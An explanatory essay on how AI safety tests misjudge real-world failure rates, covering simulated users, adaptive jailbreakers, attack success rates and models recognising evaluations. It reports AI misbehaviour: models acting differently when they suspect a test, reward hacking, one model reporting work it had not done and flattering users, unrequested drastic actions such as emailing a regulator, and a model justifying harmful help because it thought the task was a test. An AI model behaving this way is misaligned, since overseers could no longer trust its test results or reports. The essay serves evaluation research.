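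The mix of conversations in such a test is unrealistic, even if each conversation is entirely realistic. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also used conversations that were broadly representative of recent traffic. From these it estimated that 99.9534 percent of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,150 outputs. The estimate covers the model alone, without the filters around it. A test with ordinary proportions needs thousands of conversations to find a few failures of this kind, so developers who want failures to study choose hard cases instead.

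OpenAI's test for gender bias uses over 600 prompts that the company chose to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. OpenAI then divides the result by 10 to estimate the bias in typical use. This explicit linking assumption is better than presenting the raw score as a rate, but it requires the same factor to hold for every model. It fails if a new model improves mainly on the hard prompts, as in the furniture shop example.

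Hard cases are better suited to comparing models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and from human red-teamers. This is direct evidence about difficult requests, but Astra could still fail as often as Sol in use, or more often, if it has become worse at the easier requests that make up most of the traffic.

### Simulated users

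Agents add another difficulty because a user's next message depends on what the agent just said or did. A fixed list of messages soon stops making sense, so many tests have a language model play the user. In τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer is given a goal, such as returning part of an order, and talks to an agent that can look up and change records. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the customer has received the required information.

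In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent and the same 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded on 67.0 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking in between. Changing the simulated customer alone therefore shifted the success rate by nearly 9 points, which could easily decide a comparison between two agents.

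They then replaced the simulator with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and picked three tasks at each level of success, from none of the five runs to all five. Each participant tried 4 of the 18 tasks. To compare people with simulators, the researchers used a calibration error:

```
error  =  Σ w_i · | success with people_i  −  success with simulator_i |
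```

Here i is a level of difficulty, and w_i is its share of the conversations with people.

For American participants the error was 15.1 points. The overall success rates are closer, averaging 50 percent with the simulator across the chosen levels and 45.2 percent with Americans, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time with people.

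Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from the selection method. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent has a one-in-three chance of five straight failures, so some of the "impossible" tasks would probably have gone better on a sixth run with the simulator too. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop from 60 to 39 percent, however, because the average for all retail tasks was about 68 percent, and luck in the selection would more likely have raised the later figure.

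The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the difference in success grew to 19 points, although only 22 of them spoke AAVE. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

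Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people work through all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 percent with some of them. It was lower with the four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, probably because those models were bad at following the task instructions.

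The transcripts suggest why simulated customers are easier to serve. Simulators tend to give all the relevant details at the start, while a real customer may mention a return and wait for the agent to ask questions. Short messages made up 29 percent of what people wrote and 1 percent of what GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators often just tried another approach.

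Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and satisfaction ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with each other, scored 92.7. The gap was much smaller for task outcomes alone, where GPT-4o had a calibration error of 9.6 points and the groups of people differed by 8.1. A good simulator may therefore be nearly adequate for estimating how often an agent completes its tasks, even though it does not write like a customer.

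For safety tests, the difference in manner may matter more. Most of the furniture shop's improper refunds went to customers who kept pressing, so a simulated customer who politely gives up would not expose them. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49 percent of the failures with simulated users and 24 percent of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, through misunderstandings or incomplete instructions. A developer who fixes only the failures found in simulation will spend too little effort on helping confused customers.

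Better instructions for the simulator do not reliably help. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their own findings. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

Neither study had access to real customers. The participants acted out a written task, and nobody lost money if the agent got an order wrong. Both studies covered only customer service, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to areas such as coding or medicine. OpenAI nevertheless uses simulated users for sensitive subjects. Its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking include long conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance with deliberately adversarial simulated users.

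### Attackers respond to the system

Ordinary customers mostly want the same things whichever model the shop uses. Attackers choose their messages according to what works, so part of P depends on the system under test. One way to write this for a system s is

```
P_s(x)  =  (1 − a_s) · U(x)  +  a_s · A_s(x)
```

where U is the mixture of inputs from ordinary users, A_s is the mixture from attackers and a_s is the attackers' share of traffic. A new defence lowers h for some inputs, but it can also change A_s and a_s.

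Suppose a system receives 1,000 attacks a day. In 800 of them the attacker uses a trick that works half the time, and in the other 200 a trick that works 40 percent of the time, so 480 attacks succeed. The developer then blocks the first trick completely. A replay of yesterday's attacks predicts 80 successes, 83 percent fewer than before. But if every attacker switches to the second trick, 400 attacks will succeed, only 17 percent fewer than before.

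Some real attackers adapt more slowly. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times. The one with the most users, "Do Anything Now", got a toxic reply in only 16 percent of cases, while "JailMommy", with a tenth as many users, succeeded in 71 percent. A test that replayed these seven prompts would have matched a real part of WildChat's traffic fairly well for a while.

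The amount of attack traffic may also depend on the model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues counted every conversation with a flagged user message as a jailbreak attempt. Attempts made up 2.3 percent of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 23 percent of those with Vicuna-33B, which gave a flagged reply in 95 percent of those attempts. Users may have chosen the models that gave them what they wanted. But users weren't randomly assigned to models, and the counts include duplicates, so a few persistent people or scripts could also explain the difference.

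Tests with fixed attacks miss this kind of response. LLM-Fuzzer, for example, got answers to its chosen questions only after adapting its templates to the model. OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 card that its prompt injection tests "overrepresent robustness" because it can only test the attacks it knows about. Those tests also came from the same data it used for training. In March 2026 the company replaced its jailbreak test, which inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests, with one based on red-teaming exercises. In the new test, the attacker adapts its approach over several turns of conversation.

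Contestants in attack contests can also adapt, because they can read the system's replies and try again. The results then depend on who is attacking, as GPT-Red's large lead over human red-teamers showed. Even the collection of real attacks that Kaur wants would include only attacks that people had tried against the systems of its day, and training a new model to resist them would give attackers a reason to try something else.

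## Does a model behave in a test as it does in use?

A test with exactly the same mix of inputs as live traffic still gives the wrong failure rate if the model behaves differently under test (h_test differs from h_prod).

A model can recognise a test only from details in its input, such as an exam-style question or an email that no real colleague would write. It therefore helps to let x stand for the task alone and to count such details as part of the surroundings. The same task can then look real in some surroundings and staged in others.

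### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, gives an example. An AI agent finds a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose. A machine will dispense it at 15:00, and no pharmacist is on duty. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 calls this "a classic agentic safety test" and considers what the "correct" behaviour for the evaluation would be. It decides to alert someone but not to step in itself.

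Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. In this case Mythos 5 recognised the test, said so, and took the guess into account when choosing what to do. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and then do what it would have done anyway. The transcript does not show whether Mythos 5 would have acted differently with a real patient.

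The effect on a test result depends on two quantities. For a given task, let r be the chance that the model takes the situation for a test. Let a be its chance of failure when it does, and b its chance of failure when it takes the situation to be real. Then

```
h_test  =  r_test · a  +  (1 − r_test) · b
h_prod  =  r_prod · a  +  (1 − r_prod) · b

h_prod − h_test  =  (r_test − r_prod) · (b − a)
```

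Suppose the furniture shop's assistant wrongly pays 12 percent of late refund requests when it doesn't suspect a test and 4 percent when it does. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of test conversations and 5 percent of real ones, it wrongly pays 4.8 percent of these requests in the test and 11.6 percent in use. The two rates would be the same if the assistant suspected a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion didn't affect what it does.

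The formula has no term for whether the model mentions its suspicion. Such mentions matter only because researchers can read them, while r is hard to observe.

### How often models recognise tests

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways OpenAI measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. A separate instance of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and classified it as a test or as ordinary use. A monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about the process of oversight.

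The researchers applied these measures to real conversations and to a range of conventional tests, including tests for scheming (deceptive pursuit of a hidden goal), programming tasks, a mathematics contest and two of OpenAI's private tests.

| GPT-5.2 | Production conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model writes that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
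| Model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector recognised practically every test, including private ones. Its reasoning mostly mentioned obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real conversations were understandable, because the users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

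The table also shows that a model's own statements are a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that someone was testing its alignment in at most about a quarter of cases, although another instance, acting as a detector, could identify nearly all of the transcripts as tests. The detector's figure is too high because it had the complete transcript and a direct question to answer, while a model at work has only the conversation so far and may never consider whether it is being tested. The true value of r probably lies between the two figures.

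OpenAI also had GPT-5.2 write new responses to the openings of its own past conversations. All three rates were then at most 2.6 times the production rates, so the detector classified at most about 14 percent of the replays as tests. If GPT-5.2 classified conversations the same way while responding to them, r_test − r_prod would be about 0.94 for conventional tests and no more than 0.09 for replays, and the behavioural gap would shrink at least tenfold. This was a favourable case for the method because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model would continue conversations written partly by its predecessor.

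Anthropic can also look inside its own models. For Mythos 5, it compared three main measures:

- **Probes.** Researchers record the model's internal values for pairs of contrasting texts, such as one about an AI in a simulated test and one about an AI in a conversation. They then check how strongly the difference between the two appears while the model works.
- **Natural language autoencoders.** A tool translates internal values into written descriptions, and a grader counts how many of those mention a test.
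- **Follow-up questions.** At the end of the transcript, researchers ask the model how likely it is that the conversation was a synthetic evaluation.

Awareness was high on all three measures in Anthropic's automated audits. It was lowest in audits built from real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. These audits scored about the same as genuine sessions on the probes, but differed clearly from them on the other two measures. Anthropic found that the measures correlated only weakly across audits, and wrote that they might capture different kinds of awareness or simply be noisy.

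Different measures of test awareness can rank the same models differently. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than recent models in Anthropic's assessment, while the data from Petri showed the opposite. A developer who relies on a single measure could therefore conclude that awareness is falling when it is rising.

### Some real situations look like tests

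In the formula, r_prod is not always close to zero. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real but harmful conversations from WildChat. Both models wrote that they were in a test about 1 percent of the time. When Sonnet 4.5 compared real transcripts with each other, it most often mistook the harmful ones for tests.

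Anthropic distinguishes cues that a model is being tested that come from the *environment*, such as inconsistent replies from a tool, from those that come from the *task* itself. A tester can make a test more realistic by removing the environmental cues, but the task cues may be the whole point of the test, for instance when the model has to discover that another AI is scheming.

In the audits of Mythos 5, all the awareness measures were higher in scenarios that looked more suspicious. Anthropic suggests that the most exotic scenarios might make a model suspicious even if they really happened. In that case r_prod would be high too, and recognising the test would distort the result less. But if a model takes real high-stakes situations at face value, the same awareness in a test is a serious problem. Anthropic can't yet tell which is true because it has no reliable source of comparable transcripts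 from real use, even though high-stakes situations are where a wrong answer would be most dangerous.

### The realism win rate

To improve a test's realism, researchers need a measure that responds to small changes. A model's spontaneous remarks about being tested are too rare for this, and its ratings of single transcripts are unreliable. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate the realism of transcripts from 0 to 10, it sometimes gave real programming sessions very low scores.

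The researchers therefore used the *realism win rate*. A judge model compares a test transcript with many transcripts from real use, one pair at a time, and picks the more realistic one in each pair. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart and had to guess, the rate would be 50 percent.

The idea is that if a model can't tell tests from real use even when asked, it is unlikely to behave well only in tests. A low win rate is weaker evidence, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The result also depends on the real transcripts chosen for comparison. If they all show everyday programming, the judge can pick the more dramatic transcript as the test.

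### Attempts to make tests more realistic

Anthropic first changed Petri to reduce models' remarks about being tested. It added a *realism filter*, a second model that checks each step the auditor takes and returns implausible ones for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote many seed instructions by hand, adding concrete names and places so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the filter alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2 percent, the new seeds alone by 21.7 percent and the two together by 47.3 percent.

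Rates of misbehaviour stayed about the same for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more ordinary material. A lower failure rate in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

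Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt. They tested this in five scenarios about *reward hacking*, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The target had to make a program pass a test that was impossible to pass honestly, and the auditor told it not to change the test. With the real materials, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent.

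The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on the older, less realistic audits, but the evidence is thin. It comes mainly from 50 audits per condition of one model, Sonnet 4.5. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic version, with wide error bars. The judge still identified the test in about two-thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99 percent sure of its situation, in which case an experiment that never crosses that threshold would find no effect.

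Real materials helped much less when the task itself was suspicious. In another scenario, the target learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent this. With real prompts and tools, the win rate stayed near 0 percent. Making the scenario more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0 percent, and adding the real materials to that version raised it to only 19.3 percent.

Kissane and colleagues also failed to make audits of ordinary chat conversations more realistic. In a companion experiment, the auditor had a tool for writing more natural user messages. The win rate for the opening message alone rose from 23 to 47 percent, but the win rate for complete transcripts did not improve. The judge still recognised them as audits by their harmful subject matter and by stories that developed too neatly.

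### Critique refinement and DISH

If the target model is the one that notices what is wrong with a test, a tester can ask it for corrections. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, call their version of this *critique refinement*. It replaces each step of a Petri auditor with a small competition:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or the result of a tool call.
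2. An instance of the target model reads the conversation with the draft and explains what would make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another instance of the target compares the two versions and picks the more realistic one, which goes into the next round.

In the main experiment, the auditor started with four drafts and put each through two rounds of revision and comparison. The four winning versions were then compared in a knockout tournament. Every step of the audit therefore required 12 versions and 11 comparisons. Each target model judged the realism of its own audits.

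| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

All four models still recognised the test in most pairs. The rows can't show which model received the most realistic audits, because each row has a different judge. In a similar experiment with Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the win rate was already 66 percent with ordinary Petri and rose to 83 percent. Haiku was a poor judge, since it usually rated the audits as more realistic than real use.

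The target model helped choose the versions it later judged, so part of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. But it also remarked less often on being tested, as scored by other models, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

As the tests became more realistic, the auditor followed its seed instructions less closely, especially with GPT-5.5, where an adherence score fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5 mentioned the scenario's purpose in only about 9 percent of its critiques, compared with 49 percent for Opus 4.8. Its suggestions therefore tended to turn the test into a more believable conversation about something else. The win rates still rose when Ahlqvist and colleagues counted only the seeds that the auditor had followed about as well as before.

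A tester could spend the same money on a longer search. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the ordinary auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 and return to earlier points, which typically produced five to nine branches per audit. The worst branch showed more misbehaviour than critique refinement did, partly because it was the worst of several. But the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18 percent with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28 percent for critique refinement on the same seeds. Longer searches are better for showing that a failure exists, while critique refinement is better for checking how the model behaves when it has fewer reasons to suspect a test.

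The team's other method, *DISH*, changes the environment. Most coding agents run inside a program called a harness, which supplies the system prompt, the tools and occasional reminders. DISH runs the target inside a real harness, such as Claude Code, and intercepts its traffic so the auditor can still write the user's messages and the results of tool calls. In programming scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9 to 21 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1 to 3 percent for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were not statistically significant. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the best result for every model, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9 percent.

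Suspicious tasks don't explain all of the remaining gap. Ahlqvist and colleagues also began audits with the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions, so the tasks were real, and compared each audit with the session it came from. Neither critique refinement nor DISH brought the win rate to 20 percent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and combining them did not help. The simulated users and tools must still have contained giveaways.

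OpenAI did much better by keeping more of the original session. Williams and colleagues replayed OpenAI employees' coding sessions with a new model and used another model to imitate the tools. The imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the same moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. With all of these, the win rate rose from 11.6 to 49.5 percent, almost exactly the 50 percent that guessing would give.

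This figure isn't directly comparable with those for Petri. The judge was a different model, GPT-5.4, and both transcripts in each pair shared the same real opening, so they differed only in the last part. The high win rate also applies only to situations that have already occurred. A developer who wants to know how a model would respond to its own shutdown may have no real session to replay.

### How reliable is the win rate?

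Menon, working with a mentor at the AI company Goodfire, found that the order of the two transcripts affects the judge. Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely to mistake a test for real use when the test came second. Its average win rate changed by 30 to 43 percentage points, depending on the scenario. In one pair, it described a transcript as "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second. Opus 4.5 was more consistent, with a difference of 7 to 9 points.

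Showing each pair in both orders balances out this bias, but Menon found that the judges' direct comparisons still disagreed with their individual scores. When the judges scored transcripts one at a time, every test received a lower average score than every real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0 percent for the tests. In direct comparisons with balanced order, the tests' win rates were 28 to 45 percent with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and about 4 to 7 percent with Opus 4.5.

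Menon leaves open which method is better. One reason to prefer separate scores is that a model in use sees only one conversation, with nothing to compare it to. But separate scores led Sonnet 4.5 to dismiss real programming sessions in Kissane and colleagues' study.

The experiment was small, with ten test transcripts, ten real ones and two judges from the same company. It is still relevant to the rise from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, because the judge in that study was also Sonnet 4.5. A bias that affects both conditions equally is unlikely to have produced the whole increase, and two other measures also showed that real materials helped, but the size of the increase is less certain. Menon made new audits with the same kind of real materials, and Opus 4.5 never mistook one for real use in a pilot of 50 comparisons.

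### Does realism make models behave better or worse?

If models behave well because they recognise tests, more realistic tests should reveal more misbehaviour, but the evidence is mixed. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiment, misbehaviour rose with realism in both Claude models and in Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell in GPT-5.5. They also cite Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar's (2026) work on *Gram*, a similar auditing tool for Google's Gemini agents. In that work, more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero.

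These results can all be correct, because making a test more realistic usually changes the scenario as well as lowering r_test, the chance that the model recognises the test. Changing the scenario also changes a and b, the model's chances of failure.

Suppose a model recognises 60 percent of tests, and fails 5 percent of the tests it recognises and 15 percent of those it doesn't. Its overall failure rate is 9 percent. If disguising the tests better reduces recognition to 20 percent and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to 13 percent. But if the disguise also makes the tests less provocative, so that the model fails 3 percent of those it recognises and 9 percent of those it doesn't, the overall rate falls to 7.8 percent. In both cases the model recognises fewer tests than before and is still more likely to fail the ones it doesn't recognise.

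The transcripts support this explanation. Critique refinement made the audits of every target less blunt, more gradual and longer. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misbehaviour was drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these actions when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and could not reach a human. The more realistic audits no longer created these three conditions together, and GPT-5.5 reported its concerns through the available channels instead.

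Sonnet 4.6 had mostly refused openly harmful requests. It was more willing to go along when the harm was part of routine work or the user had first built up a friendly relationship, often even after its reasoning had identified the problem. Opus 4.8 more often told sympathetic users what they wanted to hear, and in long tasks it sometimes reported work it had not done. The longer audits gave it more opportunities to do so. Part of the increase for these models therefore came from a change in the kind of situation they faced, so we can't attribute all of it to lower awareness.

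Anthropic tried to isolate the effect of awareness of being tested by changing the model while keeping the scenarios the same. Researchers slightly weakened the internal patterns from their probes while Mythos 5 worked through 200 audit scenarios. They had chosen scenarios in which the model often mentioned being tested. When they weakened one pattern, associated with behaving differently when observed, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. It more often accepted authorisation it couldn't verify and bypassed approval steps. In several transcripts it noted a concern in its reasoning and then carried on.

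Anthropic calls the increases modest and in line with results for its previous models. This is the most direct evidence that recognising tests makes Claude models behave somewhat better in them, but the method is imprecise. Two other patterns linked to testing had smaller or less consistent effects. Some meaningless control patterns, made from sentences such as one about a train arriving and another about a train leaving, changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount. Weakening a pattern may also affect other traits that share it, such as friendliness.

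Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things in an apparent exercise that it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests and gave it a task about evading the safety screening of DNA orders. The model reasoned that this was probably a biosecurity evaluation and used that as part of its justification for helping. This version would probably have helped anyway, but its reasoning shows how *a* could be higher than *b*. A failure that occurs only because the model thinks the exercise isn't real is poor evidence that the same thing can happen in use.

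Some differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in use have little to do with awareness of being tested. In certain programming tasks used for training, another model grades how Mythos 5 presents its work. In these tasks, Mythos 5 often describes small decisions as judgement calls, points out its own good conduct and states that it followed the instructions. When Anthropic made the tasks look more like real use, these habits became less common. Internal signs that the model was thinking about a grader decreased only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also have encouraged the habits.

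Changes in test awareness can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models both fail 2 percent of the time when they suspect a test and 10 percent when they don't. If the old one recognises half of the tests and the new one three-quarters, their measured failure rates are 6 and 4 percent, even if both fail equally often in use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, and that it also mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Most of the improvement may well be real, since Anthropic says that awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

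## Does a high attack success rate mean frequent failure in use?

A high attack success rate shows that a test is good at making a model fail, not that the model fails often in use. Software engineers were studying this difference long before anyone attacked a language model.

### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguished two kinds of testing. In *debug testing*, the tester picks the inputs that seem most likely to expose bugs, so that programmers can remove those bugs. In *operational testing*, the tester gives the program the mix of inputs it will receive in use and watches for failures. Fuzzing and automated red-teaming are forms of debug testing.

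Operational testing requires a description of that mix, which Musa and Ackerman (1989) call the *operational profile* in *Quantifying Software Validation*. The profile consists of the inputs a program receives in use and their relative frequencies, so it is an older term for the deployment distribution P. StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper* describes a telephone product whose profile lists operations such as entering a phone number or processing a fax call, each with its probability.

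Under Musa and Ackerman's procedure, the tester chooses test cases in proportion to the profile, records how long the program runs between failures, and continues until the failure rate is low enough. If the cases are drawn strictly at random from the profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field. In practice, testers save time by limiting repetition, so failures come faster than they would in use. In Musa and Ackerman's example, failures came twice as fast, so they halved the measured rate to predict the rate in the field. A correction like this works only if the tester knows how far the test departs from the profile.

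Frankl and colleagues write that if a tester selects inputs in any way other than by the operational profile, as in debug testing, the chance of hitting a failure "bears no necessary relation" to the failure rate in use.

One reason is that users trigger some bugs far more often than others. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a classic study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults found each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults lowers the total failure rate by 0.02 failures per year, a tenth of the 0.2 gained by removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

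Frankl and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose that bug i causes a failure on a share p_i of live inputs, that each test input hits it with probability d_i, and that programmers fix every bug the test reveals. After T tests, the expected failure rate in use is

```
remaining failure rate  =  Σ p_i · (1 − d_i)^T
```

In operational testing, d_i equals p_i, but in debug testing the two can be completely different. Suppose a program has 100 obscure bugs, each affecting one live input in ten million, and one common bug affecting one in a thousand. Each debug test has a 0.5 percent chance of hitting any given obscure bug and a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the common one. At the start, half of all debug tests cause a failure, and after 1,000 tests the programmers have fixed about 99 of the obscure bugs. Yet the failure rate in use has fallen only from 0.101 percent to 0.100 percent,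 an outcome Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare". With 1,000 operational tests, the programmers would probably have found none of the obscure bugs, but they would have had a 63 percent chance of finding the common one, and the expected failure rate afterwards would be 0.038 percent.

The same formula favours debug testing when the tests trigger every bug more often than users do. For software that rarely fails, debug testing is also the only practical way to find the remaining bugs, because operational testing would take too long to produce a failure. But debug testing still can't show how reliable the software has become.

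The formula assumes that the judge is always right and that each fix removes one bug without creating others. These assumptions are doubtful for language models, since training a model to resist one attack can change how it responds to other inputs.

### What the attack success rate counts

The usual result of debug testing on a language model is an attack success rate, which people often use to compare models or attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons are unsound. They give the analogy of a medical trial in which 65 percent of patients survive on a new treatment and 40 percent on the old one. These figures would not show that the new treatment is better if the researchers had followed the first group for two years and the second for three.

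On this view, two attack success rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate comparable quantities. The tests have to match in their harmful goals, the number of attempts allowed for each goal, what counts as success, and how often their judges make mistakes. A developer who reads an attack success rate as a forecast is comparing a test with production, and the two usually differ in all four respects.

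The number of attempts matters, as it did for PAIR, because the attack success rate is often the share of *goals* that the attacker reaches, despite its name. A goal counts as reached if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

```
chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds  =  1 − (1 − p)^K
```

With p = 1 percent, this is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 98 percent for 392.

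The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison by Huang and colleagues. They reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89 percent of its goals against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 percent for a rival attack, GCG. Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses for each goal and submitted the most promising one to the judge. GCG refined its prompt over 500 steps but used only one response to the final version. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have tried 392 of the prompts GCG produced along the way.

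They then measured how often an attacker could succeed through repetition alone. They took 160 requests from another group's study of jailbreaks and sent them unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the model set to choose its words very randomly. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88 percent on the same model. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may simply come from repeated attempts.

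The formula also can't convert a published rate back into a rate per attempt, because goals differ in difficulty. A success rate of 1 percent per attempt, averaged over 100 goals, could mean that the attack has a 1 percent chance on every goal, or that it always succeeds on one goal and never on the other 99. After 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker would reach about 63 goals in the first case and one in the second.

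Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The success rate for single attempts stayed at about 20 percent over most of the range, but the share of goals reached at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because fewer goals were almost impossible to reach.

Developers' own reports can also leave the unit unclear. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total, and reported four cases in which a response was more harmful than a standard refusal. Those four cases are prompts, each of which could have produced between one and five harmful responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. A forecast needs the rate per response because users receive responses, but the card does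 not contain enough information to calculate it exactly.

Kaur argues that when an attacker adapts, the whole campaign should count as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one. A second trial has to start again from the beginning, without using what the first revealed.

A success rate can also be high because a study counts harmless answers as successes. In the study that supplied the 160 requests, 31 to 52 percent of them succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model, so either the models were very unsafe or the requests were not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering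 two would not. The study had reported a success rate of over 80 percent in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes may have been answers that the policy allowed.

### When the judge is wrong

Even if two tests agree on what counts as a failure, their judges can make different mistakes. Let f be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and e the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate m is then, on average,

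```
m  =  s · f  +  e · (1 − f)
```

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half of the time and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each, but the measured failure rates are 46 and 60 percent. The judge catches 76 percent of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16 percent of its acceptable responses, compared with 90 and 30 percent for the second model. Its errors therefore understate the first model's failure rate and overstate the second's.

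Researchers who attacked Claude 2.1 found that their judges often misclassified its distinctive style of safe response as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. Attack methods can also cause false alarms, because gibberish in a prompt may cause the target to produce nonsense that a judge misclassifies as compliance.

False alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are rare, which is a problem at the start of a GPTFuzzer run and a worse one in live traffic. Suppose a model fails 10 times in 100,000 turns of live conversation, and the judge catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It will raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly nine out of ten flags are wrong and the measured failure rate is about eleven times the true one. In an attack test with a true failure rate of 50 percent, the same judge would measure 50.05 percent. A judge that performs well on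 attacks may therefore not measure failures accurately in production.

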